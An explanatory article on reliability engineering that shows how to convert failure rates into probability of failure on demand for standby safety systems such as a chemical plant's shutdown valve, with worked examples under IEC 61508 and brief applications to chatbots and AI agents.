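# Estimating failure-on-demand probability from failure rates observed over limited periods

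## Failure rates, demands and exposure

Reliability engineering uses tests and operating records to estimate how often equipment and software fail. Its two main measures are failure rate and probability of failure on demand. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of time, such as two a year. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a given occasion when it is needed. Operating records usually yield a rate, because operators log failures by date. Deciding whether to rely on a system often requires the probability, and converting a rate to a probability depends on what the operator counted and how much opportunity the system had to fail.

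A hypothetical chemical plant has a standby shutdown system made up of a temperature sensor, some logic, and a valve that cuts off the feed when the reactor overheats. The system does nothing visible for almost the whole year. Last year the reactor overheated four times, and the valve closed each time. The plant manager wants to know whether it will close the next time. "It worked for a year" fairly describes the record but combines 8,760 hours of waiting with four closures, which are evidence about different ways of failing.

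The valve may have seized unnoticed since its last closure, or it may be sound until the signal comes and then jam while closing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, which draws its examples from nuclear plants, lists the hidden seizure as a "standby failure" and the jam as a "failure on demand". The chance of a hidden seizure grows with waiting time, while the chance of a jam depends on use. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, as excerpted in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, compares a failure of the jamming kind to a throw of a die, where the chance of a two is 1/6 however long the die has lain on the table. Here, the probability of failure on demand (pfd, or p) covers both kinds, because the feed keeps running either way.

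### The terms

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the shutdown example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | | One occasion that requires the system to do its job | One overheating signal |
| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | p | Probability that the system fails when a demand arrives | Unknown: the manager's question |
| Demand rate | δ | Average number of demands per unit of time | 4 per year |
| Failure rate | λ | Rate per unit of time at which a working item breaks, whether or not anyone notices | Unknown: how often the valve seizes |
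| Failure-event rate | φ | Rate per unit of time at which failed demands occur | None observed in the year |
| Observation window | T | Period over which someone counted failures | 1 year |
| Exposure | | Total opportunity to fail, in a stated unit | 8,760 standby hours, or 4 demands |

Failure must be defined before failures are counted. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes the broad definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, under which an item fails when it loses the ability to provide a required function or operates in any way other than the required one. By this definition, a valve fails if it stays open when signalled to close or if it closes without a signal. A spurious closure stops production for a day, while a valve that stays open may lead to the loss of the reactor. The manager's question concerns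 only the valve that stays open, so p refers only to that failure.

The rates λ and φ are easy to confuse because both are measured in failures per year, but λ counts breakages and φ counts failed demands. If the valve seizes in March and a mechanic frees it in April, before any signal arrives, the breakage counts towards λ but not φ. If three signals arrive while the valve is stuck, one breakage causes three failed demands. So φ depends on how often the reactor overheats as well as on the valve, and a plant that overheats more often can have a higher φ with identical hardware.

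λ also carries a condition: it applies only to an item that is still working. Idaho National Laboratory defines the failure rate of an item that can fail only once through the chance that it fails in the next short interval, given that it has survived so far. A valve that seized in March cannot seize again until someone repairs it, and the weeks in between do not belong in the exposure for λ.

Many comparisons get exposure wrong. The laboratory's glossary defines exposure time as the length of time during which the events of interest can occur, and requires a stated unit, such as reactor-critical-years or site-calendar-hours. Ten identical valves observed for one year have an observation window of one year but an exposure of ten valve-years. When exposure is counted in demands, not every closure counts. After maintenance, a crew tests the valve and keeps working on it until it passes. This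 return-to-service test can show that no hidden fault remains, but according to the glossary it provides no information about the probability of failure on a later demand, because the procedure guarantees a pass. If two of the manager's four closures were such tests, the exposure is two demands.

### Why a rate can exceed 1

A failure rate has a unit, and its numerical value depends on that unit. A pump that stops three times a year has a failure rate of 3 per year, which is the same as 0.25 per month or about 0.00034 per hour. Unlike a rate, which can exceed 1, a probability has no unit and always lies between 0 and 1.

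Failure rates and failure probabilities are easily confused because their values are nearly equal when small. Over a short interval, the rate multiplied by the length of the interval is approximately the expected number of failures and, when failures come one at a time, also approximately the probability of a failure. For the pump, both are about 0.00034 over an hour. Over a year, the expected number of stoppages is 3, while the probability of at least one is about 95% if stoppages come at a constant rate. Adams (2017), in the NASA note *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, warns against treating a failure probability as a failure rate and against calculating the probability of success as one minus the failure rate.

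The standards' terminology has sometimes blurred the difference between a failure rate and a probability. IEC 61508 uses the abbreviation PFH, which readers naturally expand to "probability of failure per hour". The 2010 edition drops that phrase but keeps the abbreviation, which now means the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour.

### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

Nearly every calculation about failure records starts from one of two simple models. One counts demands and the other runs on a clock.

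A series of demands forms a Bernoulli process if each demand ends in either success or failure, the probability of failure p is the same every time, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of exactly k failures in n demands is then C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n demands fail. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the shutdown valve had a 10% chance of failing on each demand, it would still close on all four demands with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the manager would probably see a year without failures even with a valve this poor.

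The usual picture of this model is an urn of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs, so the odds are the same for every draw. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* applies the picture to computer programs. Each ball is an input, white if the program handles it correctly and black if it does not. A deterministic program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but its failures can still be treated statistically because nobody knows which input will arrive next. This settles an old objection that statistics cannot apply to software failures because they are design faults. The value of p depends on both the program and its mix of inputs, so a new group of users can change p even if the code stays the same.

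The urn model also requires that the program begin each demand from the same starting state and that someone notice every failure. If the program carries over memory from earlier work, its failure probability may not stay constant. The chapter illustrates unreliable observation with a blind person who draws the balls and guesses their colours. Even if every ball were white, about half the reports would be "black". At the plant, failures could instead be counted as successes. If the log records only that the controller sent the signal, and nobody checked that the valve shut fully, some of the four recorded successes may have been failures.

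Independence is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe it as reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. They also explain that it can break down because inputs that cause failure often lie close together, so a system whose inputs drift into such a region fails several times in a row. In their view, an assessor can never be certain that independence holds. This seems right even for the valve, since a spell of dirty feed could make two consecutive closures fail.

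The Poisson process replaces demands with continuous time. It assumes that failures occur one at a time, at a constant rate λ, and that what happens in one period doesn't affect any other. The number of failures in a time t then averages λt, and the probability of exactly k failures is (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!. The probability of none is e^(−λt). The process has no memory, so an item that has run for five years is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. This is false for items that wear out, which become more likely to fail with age, and for software whose owners fix bugs as they find them, which becomes less likely to fail. An item that breaks and stays broken fails only once, so for the valve the model describes either the time until it breaks or a series of breakages, each promptly repaired.

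Adams uses both models to estimate the chance of a flood within ten years on land that an official map places in a "100-year floodplain". The Poisson model, with a constant rate of 1/100 per year, gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The Bernoulli model, which treats each year as a separate trial with a flood probability of 1/100, gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The results are close because the annual rate is small. Treating a year as one trial does not work for the pump that stops three times a year, because a probability cannot equal 3.

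The Bernoulli model gives the probability p that the next demand fails, but not when that demand will come, so converting p into failures per year requires a separate model of how demands arrive. The Poisson model gives a rate of failure over time, which isn't enough to determine the probability of failure on demand. To answer the manager's question, the valve's breakage rate has to be combined with how long a seized valve stays undiscovered.

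### Three things people call the probability of failure

In ordinary use, "the probability of failure" can mean the probability that equipment fails on one demand, that it is broken at a random moment, or that it fails at least once in a period. These probabilities can differ enormously for the same equipment.

A relay might never deteriorate while idle but jam in one operation out of 200. Its probability of being broken at a random moment is zero, and its probability of failing on a single demand is 0.5%. Its probability of failing at least once in a year rises with the number of demands, from about 2% with four to about 87% with 400.

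Suppose instead that the plant's valve seized on 25 November and stayed seized for 36 days, until the annual inspection found it on 31 December. A signal at a randomly chosen moment of that year would have had about a 10% chance of arriving while the valve was stuck. All four real signals came before November, so the record of demands showed no failures, even though the valve would certainly have failed if a signal had come on 30 December. This is a dormant failure, one that stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it, and no number of earlier successes rules it out.

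IEC 61508 defines PFDavg, the standard measure for rarely used safety systems, as the mean unavailability of the safety function, which is the probability that the system is not in a state to work, averaged over some period. Marvin Rausand's textbook on the standard interprets PFDavg as the average proportion of time during which the item cannot perform its function. If demands come at random times, this is also the probability that the system is broken when a demand occurs.

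*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that PFDavg is not the same as p. Software that restarts cleanly between demands is always available, so its mean unavailability is zero, but it may respond wrongly to some inputs, so its p can take any value. The argument holds for PFDavg as defined in the main clause of the definition and in Rausand's textbook. However, a note to the same definition says that failures caused by the demands themselves also contribute to PFDavg, through their own probability per demand. An engineer who follows the note gets a figure above zero for the software, while one who computes only the proportion of time out of service gets zero. The practical lesson is to distrust any software pfd derived from downtime alone. These definitions date from 2010, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic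 safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft meant to replace them.

The manager needs the probability that the shutdown system will fail on a demand, whether from a hidden seizure or a jam. IEC 61508 sets its targets per demand or per hour, depending on how often a system must act. At the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, a system that acts only rarely must fail on fewer than one demand in ten on average, while one that acts often or continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

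For a chatbot answering requests, the relevant measure is also the probability of failure on demand (pfd), with each request counted as a demand. Salako and Zhao write about protection software for nuclear plants, but their distinction applies here too. Software that acts on demand suits a Bernoulli process and a pfd, while software that runs continuously suits a continuous-time model and a failure rate. The probability that a chatbot is broken at a random moment measures outages, and has little to do with the quality of its answers. The probability of at least one failure in a period becomes uninformative as requests accumulate, because it approaches 1. A chatbot that fails one request in 100,000 and receives a million requests a day will almost certainly fail today, about ten times. A user wants to know the probability that a single request fails, while the company that handles the complaints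 wants the expected number of failures. Randomness in a chatbot's wording does not by itself invalidate the Bernoulli model. Memory is a bigger problem, because the second message in a conversation does not start from the same state as the first.

An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a long task on its own, has no obvious series of separate demands while it runs. It is more natural to use a failure rate per hour and the probability of at least one failure during the run. At a constant rate of 0.01 failures per hour, that probability is about 1% for a one-hour run, 8% for an eight-hour run and 33% for a forty-hour run, so it means little without the length of the run. One can instead treat each whole task as a demand, which works tolerably if the tasks are alike in length and difficulty. If they are not, p changes whenever the mix of tasks does. The control that lets a supervisor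 halt the agent, however, stands idle until someone needs it, like the valve, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails on the next demand.

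## Converting a failure rate into a probability of failure on demand

Suppose valves of this kind seize at a constant rate λ of 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years of service on average. Any measured rate is uncertain, but this example treats the rate as exact. The rate alone does not determine the probability p that the valve will fail on the next signal, because p also depends on how long a seizure lasts before someone finds it. The first step in calculating p is to find the probability that the valve has seized by a given time.

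### From a rate to a probability over time

Cut a period t into n short intervals. A working valve breaks in any one of them with a probability of about λt/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−λt). The probability that the valve has broken by time t is therefore

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

Over ten years this gives a probability of 18.1%. Multiplying the rate by the time gives 0.2 (20%), which is the average number of breakages in ten years if a mechanic repairs each one at once. This product is larger than the probability because it includes repeat breakages, while the probability counts a valve only once however often it breaks. When λt is small, repeat breakages are rare and the two figures nearly agree.

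| λt | Exact probability, 1 − e^(−λt) | Overstatement if λt is used instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.950 | More than threefold |

Up to about 0.1 the error is smaller than the uncertainty in almost any measured rate, and engineers reasonably ignore it.

If the rate changes with age, the accumulated rate replaces λt, as MathPages' *The Failure Rate Function* explains. For an item with a failure rate of 0.01 per year for five years and 0.05 per year for the next five, the accumulated rate is 0.3, so the chance of failure within the ten years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

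Converting a probability of failure F over a time t back to a failure rate requires a logarithm: λ = −ln(1 − F)/t. Engineers sometimes divide F by t instead and call the result a "probability per hour". MathPages gives the example of a system with a failure rate of 1/100 per hour. After 100,000 hours it has almost certainly failed, so F is practically 1 and the division gives 0.00001 per hour, a thousand times too low. The result keeps falling as t grows, even though the failure rate is the same. After ten million hours it is 0.0000001 per hour, a hundred times below the limit for the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

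### Averaging over the test interval

For a standby valve, t is the time since someone last confirmed that the valve worked. If a crew tests the valve at regular intervals τ, the test reveals every seizure, and the crew restores the valve to as good as new, then the probability that the valve is stuck is zero just after each test and rises along F(t) until the next one. A note in IEC 61508 calls the resulting graph a saw tooth curve.

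With λ = 0.02 per year and a test every 31 December, the manager's valve has about a 1% chance of being stuck at the end of June and about a 2% chance on the night before the test. So λτ, the figure people reach for first, is the probability for the worst moment of the cycle. A signal that comes at a random moment meets the average height of the curve:

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2.

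The approximation holds because the curve is nearly a straight line when λτ is small, and a straight line that rises from zero has an average of half its final height. The same result follows because the valve has a probability of about λτ of seizing during the interval, and if it does, it seizes on average halfway through and stays stuck for the remaining half. For the manager's valve, PFDavg is 1%. The shortcut λτ/2 overstates the exact average by 3% when λτ is 0.1 and by 36% when it is 1, and is more than twice the exact average when λτ is 3.

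Failures at these rates are hard to observe. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand based on Rausand's textbook, gives the example of a component that has two hidden failures per million hours and is tested once a year. It passes about 56 annual tests on average before it fails one, although its PFDavg is close to 1%. At a site with 25 such components, a test fails about every two years on average.

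A plant can usually change the test interval τ more easily than the failure rate λ, but shortening the interval helps only with failures that the test can reveal. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a worked calculation from the British safety regulator HSE, describes a valve on a plant that shuts down only every four years. The valve's dangerous failure rate is 0.016 per year, so with testing only at shutdowns its PFDavg is 0.016 × 4/2, or 0.032. Every three months, operators could move the valve part of the way without stopping production, which would reveal a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid. These failures account for 0.009 of the 0.016. The remaining 0.007 includes failures such as a valve that closes without sealing, which would be found only at the shutdown. The two groups would then contribute about 0.001 and 0.014 to PFDavg, for a total of 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would leave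 0.014. HSE invented the figures for illustration, but any test that exercises only part of the function leaves some PFDavg that more frequent testing cannot remove.

If the plant keeps running without protection during a repair, the average fraction of time out of service grows by λ times the repair time. Lundteigen and Rausand consider an undersea valve that fails eight times per million hours, is tested every six months, and takes a month to repair because the operator has to hire a rig. Repairs add 0.0058 to the 0.0175 from hidden failures, but they add nothing if the operator stops production while the valve is out.

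If either of two valves can cut off the feed, a demand fails only when both are stuck. For independent valves tested on the same day, the average probability of this is approximately (λτ)²/3. Squaring the average for a single valve, λτ/2, gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both valves are most likely to be stuck at the same time, late in the interval. Even (λτ)²/3 is usually too low, since dirt or a bad batch of parts can disable both valves together. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three components, of which two must work, shared causes account for 10% of each component's failure rate but about 87% of the system's PFDavg.

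### Failures that happen only on demand

A valve that jams while closing has no hidden period to average over. If demands arrive at an average rate δ, a period T brings δT demands on average. If each fails with probability p, the average number of failed demands is pδT. Dividing by T gives the failure-event rate:

φ = δp, and therefore p = φ/δ.

This holds for the averages even if failures come in clusters, provided p is the average failure probability over the demands that actually arrive. The relay from the earlier example jams in one operation out of 200, so it averages two failures a year in a plant that operates it 400 times a year and 0.02 failures a year in a plant that operates it four times a year. Calculating the 1 in 200 from the failures per year also requires the number of operations per year.

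Risk analysts use the same relation in the other direction, to find how often accidents will happen. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, describes the usual method in the process industry, which multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of failure of each protective layer. If a reactor overheats four times a year, the shutdown system fails on 1.5% of demands and a relief valve fails on 1%, the reactor overheats with neither protection working 0.0006 times a year. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the overheating.

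The manager's valve can both seize unnoticed and jam while closing. Write U for the average probability that it has already seized and q for the probability that a sound valve jams. Then

p = U + (1 − U)q ≈ λτ/2 + q

when both terms are small. With U at 1% and q at 0.5%, p is about 1.5%. At four demands a year that means 0.06 failed demands a year, or one in about 17 years. This is a little pessimistic, because the four signals also show whether the valve works.

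### Low-demand and high-demand modes

If the valve is seized when a shutdown signal arrives, the shutdown fails, but the plant discovers the fault and a mechanic frees the valve before the next test. The formula λτ/2 assumes that every seizure lasts until the next test, so it overstates p when demands arrive more often than tests.

IEC 61508 divides safety functions into three modes. A function is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, without separate demands. The standard sets targets for PFDavg in low-demand mode and for the average frequency of dangerous failures (PFH) in the other two. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, suggest PFDavg for an emergency shutdown function and PFH for a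 signalling function that controls the position of a railway switch. A failed shutdown function may well be found and repaired before anyone needs it, whereas a failed signalling function may endanger a train almost at once.

For a single item the change from one mode to the other is gradual, and one formula covers it. Assume that demands arrive at random, that a failed demand leads to prompt repair, and that λτ is small. Then hidden breakages cause failed demands at the rate

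φ = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)].

The square bracket is the chance that a demand arrives between the breakage and the next test, averaged over the possible times of the breakage. When demands are much rarer than tests, the bracket is approximately δτ/2, so φ is approximately the demand rate multiplied by λτ/2. When demands are much more frequent than tests, the bracket approaches 1 because nearly every breakage causes a failed demand. φ is then approximately λ, and further testing at the same interval has little effect.

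For the manager's valve, with four demands a year and an annual test, the bracket is 0.75. Seizures cause about 0.015 failed demands a year, so they contribute about 0.4% to p, compared with the 1% the low-demand formula gave.

The error depends on δτ, the average number of demands between tests, but a threshold of one demand a year ignores the test interval τ. A valve with one demand a year and a test every four years counts as low-demand under the standard, yet λτ/2 is as inaccurate for it as for the manager's valve. HSE's rule of thumb, that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below 1, is a better guide. The first edition of the standard had a second criterion of this kind, which required demands to come no more than twice as often as tests. At that limit, the low-demand formula overstates p by about 76%. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions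 (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the old criterion as requiring at least two tests between demands, but the criterion actually permitted up to two demands between tests.

For a single valve, the overstatement is conservative, but it can lead to expensive extra testing. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a function that opens the outlet of a gas-collecting drum when the pressure rises too high. Its sensor, logic unit and valve together fail dangerously 4.1 times per million hours. At two demands a year, the tolerable accident frequency requires a PFDavg of 0.005, and λτ/2 then requires a test about every 2,400 hours, or 3.6 a year. At 20 demands a year, this rises to 36 tests a year. If the tolerable frequency is also ten times lower, it rises to about 359, almost one a day, which would wear out the equipment. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 permits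 either PFDavg or PFH in high-demand mode but gives no guidance on how to choose. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend that the industry develop a method that gives credit for successful responses to real demands as well as scheduled tests.

Systems with a backup need more care, because the high-demand formula can underestimate their accident rate. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a system with two channels, either of which could do the job. The formula includes only the cases where one channel breaks while the other is under repair. At intermediate demand rates, a broken channel can also go unnoticed until the other one breaks, and the formula leaves these cases out. As demands became more frequent, the simulated accident rate rose to a peak and then fell for a while, because demands had begun to reveal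 single broken channels before the second one failed. That benefit exists only if someone checks both channels after each demand, since a successful shutdown shows only that at least one of them worked.

IEC's 2025 draft defines each of the three modes separately, so they will remain in the next edition of the standard if the draft is adopted. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

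### The circular product

Most operators have no rate from a maker and estimate one from their own log. With n failures in an observation window T, the estimated rate is n/T. To get "the probability of failure", it is easy to multiply this rate by the same T, which gives

(n/T) × T = n.

The calculation returns the number of failures that went into it. One failure gives 1, whether the observation period was a week or ten years. Three failures give 3, and no failures give 0, which would mean that failure is impossible.

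Putting n/T into the exponential formula prevents probabilities above 1, but the calculation is still circular. T cancels, so one failure gives 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, whether the window was a week or a decade. This figure estimates the chance of at least one failure in another window of the same length, and even that estimate is unreliable when the window is short. It is not the probability that the next demand fails. If the system received 200 demands during the window and failed on one, the estimate of p is 1/200, whatever the window's length.

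With N identical units, the same multiplication gives a useful result, the share of units that failed. Suppose 100 valves go a year without a test, and an inspection then finds eight of them seized. The rate is roughly 8/100 per valve-year, and multiplying by one year gives 0.08. This is a fair estimate of the chance that a valve seizes within a year, though the operator could have read it from the inspection report without calculating a rate. A more careful calculation leaves out the time after each seizure. If the seizures were spread evenly over the year, the exposure was about 96 valve-years, the rate is 0.083 per year, and 1 − e^(−0.083) again gives 8%.

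However, the 8% is the probability that a valve is stuck at the end of the year, the top of the sawtooth. For a demand at a random moment in the year, the probability is half that, about 4%.

The share n/N is also not a probability if a unit can fail more than once, like the pump that stops three times a year. MathPages gives a similar example in which an 80% chance of rain on each of five days adds up to 4, the average number of rainy days.

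### Do software failures count towards PFDavg?

Under a note in IEC 61508, PFDavg includes failures caused by demands, so it would count wrong responses from software that is always available. But the computer scientist Peter Ladkin offers a mathematical proof in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* that these responses contribute nothing to PFDavg.

Ladkin says that a demand fails at time t if it arrives at t and the software is either unavailable or produces a wrong result. He then averages over a period by integrating over time. The wrong-result term is non-zero only at the instants when demands arrive. These instants are isolated, so their total length is zero however many there are (they form a set of measure zero). The term therefore integrates to zero, which leaves only the proportion of time when the software is unavailable.

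The demands do have measure zero, but the proof gets zero for software because it treats two kinds of failure inconsistently. Ladkin's definition of a failed demand requires a demand to arrive for both unavailability and wrong results, while his integral requires one only for wrong results. If the integral required a demand for both, the unavailability term would vanish too, and a valve welded open for the whole year would have an average failure probability of zero. If it required a demand for neither, it would average the probability that the system would fail if a demand came at time t. That average is U + (1 − U)q, where q is now the probability that available software gives a wrong response.

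A time average weights each state of the system by how long it lasts, so failures on demand, which are brief, barely affect it. A manager deciding whether to rely on a shutdown system needs an average over demands instead. Software that is always ready but mishandles one demand in 100 has a p of 1%, and at a plant with four demands a year it would fail about once in 25 years on average.

Ladkin's claim holds in a narrower form. If PFDavg means only mean unavailability, it excludes wrong results from available software. But the definition in IEC 61508 refers to unavailability "when a demand occurs". One of the standard's notes counts failures caused by demands, and another adds that tests cannot detect these failures, so analysts must identify them and account for them separately. Testing the manager's valve every month would cut the contribution from seizures to less than 0.1% but leave the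 0.5% from jams unchanged. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), which describes a Norwegian method for the same kind of equipment, also includes software failures when it quantifies safety unavailability.

Ladkin's own closing model leads to the same formula with U and q. He describes software as two processes, one that fails with probability p while the software is ready and one that fails with probability 1 while it is not, and weights them by how often a demand finds the software in each state. For rare demands U is usually tiny. For example, software that takes ten seconds to respond and reset, four times a year, is unavailable for 40 seconds, or about one millionth of the year. But a program that hangs between demands behaves like a seized valve, and λτ/2 applies to it until a test or a restart clears the fault.

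### Choosing a formula

The choice of conversion depends on whether failures accumulate while the system is on standby or occur when it operates, and on how often demands occur compared with tests. A log that gives only n and T is not enough for any of the estimates of p below. They also require either the number of demands, or both the test interval and how each failure was discovered.

| Case | Quantity wanted | Formula |
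|---|---|---|
| Item in continuous operation, such as a pump or an AI agent on a long task | Probability of at least one failure within t | 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt if λt is below 0.1 |
| Standby item, with demands much rarer than tests | p at a random moment | 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), or about λτ/2 |
| The same item just before a test | p at the worst moment | 1 − e^(−λτ), or about λτ |
| Single standby item, with demands much more frequent than tests | Failed demands per unit of time, and p | φ ≈ λ, and p ≈ λ/δ |
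| Item that fails only when used, such as a relay or a chatbot answering requests | p | φ/δ, which is failed demands divided by all demands |
| Standby item that can also fail when used, with demands much rarer than tests | p | About λτ/2 + q |
| N identical units, each observed for t, of which n failed | Probability that a unit fails within t | n/N |

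## Why short observation windows mislead

Converting a month's failure record into a probability of failure on demand can give a result that is wrong by a factor of six or more. Using the exact formula, 1 − e^(−λt), doesn't help, because multiplying the failure rate by time (λt) is already accurate over short periods. For the manager's valve, λt overstates the exact probability by about 10% over ten years, 1% over one year and 0.08% over a month.

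Both expressions give almost the same value for the probability that the valve breaks before the month ends. But the plant manager wants the probability that the system fails when the next signal arrives. The difference between these probabilities depends on how many demands the month contains and on whether failures need time to build up. A month's log may also be missing failures that nobody has noticed yet. Chance variation in small counts is a further problem, but the errors described here would remain even if the analyst knew every average exactly.

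### The number of demands in the window

Suppose long experience at many plants has shown that p is 0.01 for one type of shutdown system, and that these plants average two demands a year. The failure-event rate φ, which equals δp, is then 0.02 failed demands per plant per year. A new plant installs the system for a one-month trial. An engineer multiplies φ by the length of the trial and reports a failure probability of 0.02/12, or 0.0017, which is one sixth of the true p.

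Substituting δp for φ shows where the six comes from:

φT = δTp.

The product is p multiplied by δT, where δT is the expected number of demands in the window. At two demands a year, a one-month window has an average of one sixth of a demand, so the product is one sixth of p. The engineer's 0.0017 is a good estimate of the chance that the trial will include a failed shutdown, but that chance is small mainly because the trial will probably include no shutdown signal.

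| Window T | Expected demands, δT | φT | Compared with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 26 times too low |
| 1 month | 0.17 | 0.0017 | 6 times too low |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.01 | Equal |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.02 | 2 times too high |
| 5 years | 10 | 0.1 | 10 times too high |
| 50 years | 100 | 1 | 100 times too high |

The exponential formula noticeably changes the estimates only for the longest windows, and those are still too high. Over five years it gives 0.095 instead of 0.1, which is more than nine times too high. Over 50 years it gives 0.63 instead of 1, which is 63 times too high.

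Six months gives the right answer because it is the average time between demands, 1/δ, and multiplying by 1/δ is the same as dividing by δ. A similar coincidence may help to explain why people still use the shortcut. Many protective systems face roughly one demand a year, and engineers usually quote failure rates per year, so the failure rate is numerically close to the probability of failure on demand, and anyone who checks the shortcut on such a system will find that it works.

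Multiplying the failure-event rate by a fixed period gives poor estimates of failure-on-demand probability for systems with very different demand rates. A chatbot that receives a million requests a day gets one every 0.09 seconds on average. If it fails on one request in 100,000, multiplying its failure-event rate by one minute gives 0.007, which is about 700 times too high. For an emergency stop button pressed once in ten years, multiplying by a full year gives an estimate ten times too low. Whether a window is short depends on the number of demands in it, so a month is a very long window for the chatbot but a very short one for the button.

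A short log with no failures is misleading because the system may never have been called on to act. If demands arrive at random at an average of two a year, 85% of one-month windows contain none. A shutdown system that could never close its valve would therefore still have an 85% chance of finishing a one-month trial without a recorded failure.

In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the formula for the probability of failure over an interval does not properly account for the number of demands. It multiplies the pfd, p, by the probability that n demands occur, then sums over all values of n. These probabilities add up to 1, so the total is p, however long the interval is. Multiplying each term by n would give the expected number of failed demands, δTp, where δ is the demand rate and T is the length of the interval. Replacing p in each term with 1 − (1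 − p)^n would give the probability of at least one failed demand.

The remedy is to count the demands and divide the number of failures by that count. If the shutdown log doesn't list demands, another record often does. For instance, the plant's temperature history would show every time the reactor overheated, including any the shutdown controller missed. If an analyst has to guess the demand rate δ, an error in the guess will also distort the estimate of p. Assuming four demands a year when there were only two, for example, would cut the estimate in half.

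### Failures that do not depend on time

Counting demands correctly gives a fair estimate of the failure-on-demand probability, p, under the conditions in which those demands occurred. The estimate may not hold when the system has been idle for longer than it was before those demands.

NUREG/CR-6823, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook on estimating failure probabilities, sets out two models for equipment that must change state when needed, such as a valve that has to open or a generator that has to start. In the failure-on-demand model, the equipment has the same probability of failing each time, however long it has been idle, and the analyst estimates that probability by dividing failures by demands. In the standby model, the equipment breaks unnoticed at a constant rate while idle, and the analyst estimates that rate by dividing failures by standby hours.

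The failure-on-demand and standby models can fit the same record equally well. If 1,000 yearly tests turn up about 19 failures, one analyst can report a failure probability of 1.9% per demand and another a failure rate of about 2.1 per million hours. Analysts cannot tell from this record which model is right, because every test followed an idle period of the same length. If the plant switched to weekly tests, the failure probability per demand would stay the same under the failure-on-demand model but fall by a factor of 52 under the standby model.

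Real equipment usually does some of each, so its p is the same kind of sum as for the manager's valve:

p = p0 + λτ/2,

where p0 is everything that doesn't depend on time since the last test. Besides q, the chance that a sound valve jams, it includes damage and mistakes from the tests themselves. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several, among them defects that a test introduces and that cause a failure later, crews who reconnect a component wrongly, and crews who test the wrong component. A valve that a crew leaves disconnected is out of action from the first hour of the interval, so shortening the interval does nothing to lower the chance that a demand finds it that way.

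If p0 = 0.001 and λ = 0.000002 per hour, then with weekly tests (τ = 168 hours), λτ/2 is about 0.00017 and p is about 0.00117. With yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours), λτ/2 is 0.00876 and p is 0.00976. Most failures are jams under weekly testing and seizures under yearly testing.

An analyst sees only the share of tests that fail. Each test comes at the end of a cycle, when failure is most likely, so this share is p0 + λτ instead of the cycle average, p0 + λτ/2. The share is 0.13% for weekly tests and 1.85% for yearly ones. If the analyst then adopts only one of the handbook's models, the predictions are as follows.

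| Model, and the tests used to fit it | Predicted p with weekly tests | Predicted p with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.00117 | 0.00976 |
| Standby rate only, yearly tests | 0.00018 (6.6 times too low) | 0.0093 (5% too low) |
| Standby rate only, weekly tests | 0.00067 (43% too low) | 0.0348 (3.6 times too high) |
| Constant probability only, yearly tests | 0.0185 (16 times too high) | 0.0185 (1.9 times too high) |
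| Constant probability only, weekly tests | 0.0013 (14% too high) | 0.0013 (7.3 times too low) |

The rate fitted to weekly tests is 8 per million hours, four times the true λ. Three quarters of the failures in those tests were jams, which the analyst has wrongly attributed to idle time. Applied over a year, this inflated rate gives the 3.6-fold overestimate. The rate fitted to yearly tests is nearly right, at 2.1 per million hours, but it barely accounts for jams. A plant that relied on it would expect weekly tests to cut p by a factor of 52, but the actual reduction would be a factor of about 8.

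The bottom right corner of the table shows the most dangerous mistake for a short record. New equipment often goes through a trial with frequent tests and then enters service with rare ones. For example, 1,000 valves might be on trial for three months, each tested every week. Of the 13,000 tests, about 17 fail, 13 of them because of jams. The valves then go into service with yearly tests. At the first annual round, about 18 or 19 of the 1,000 fail, only one of them because of a jam. The trial included plenty of demands, but no valve sat idle for more than a week, so its failure share of 0.13% is of very little use for predicting how a valve will perform after months of waiting. More weekly tests would make that figure more precise but would not fix this problem.

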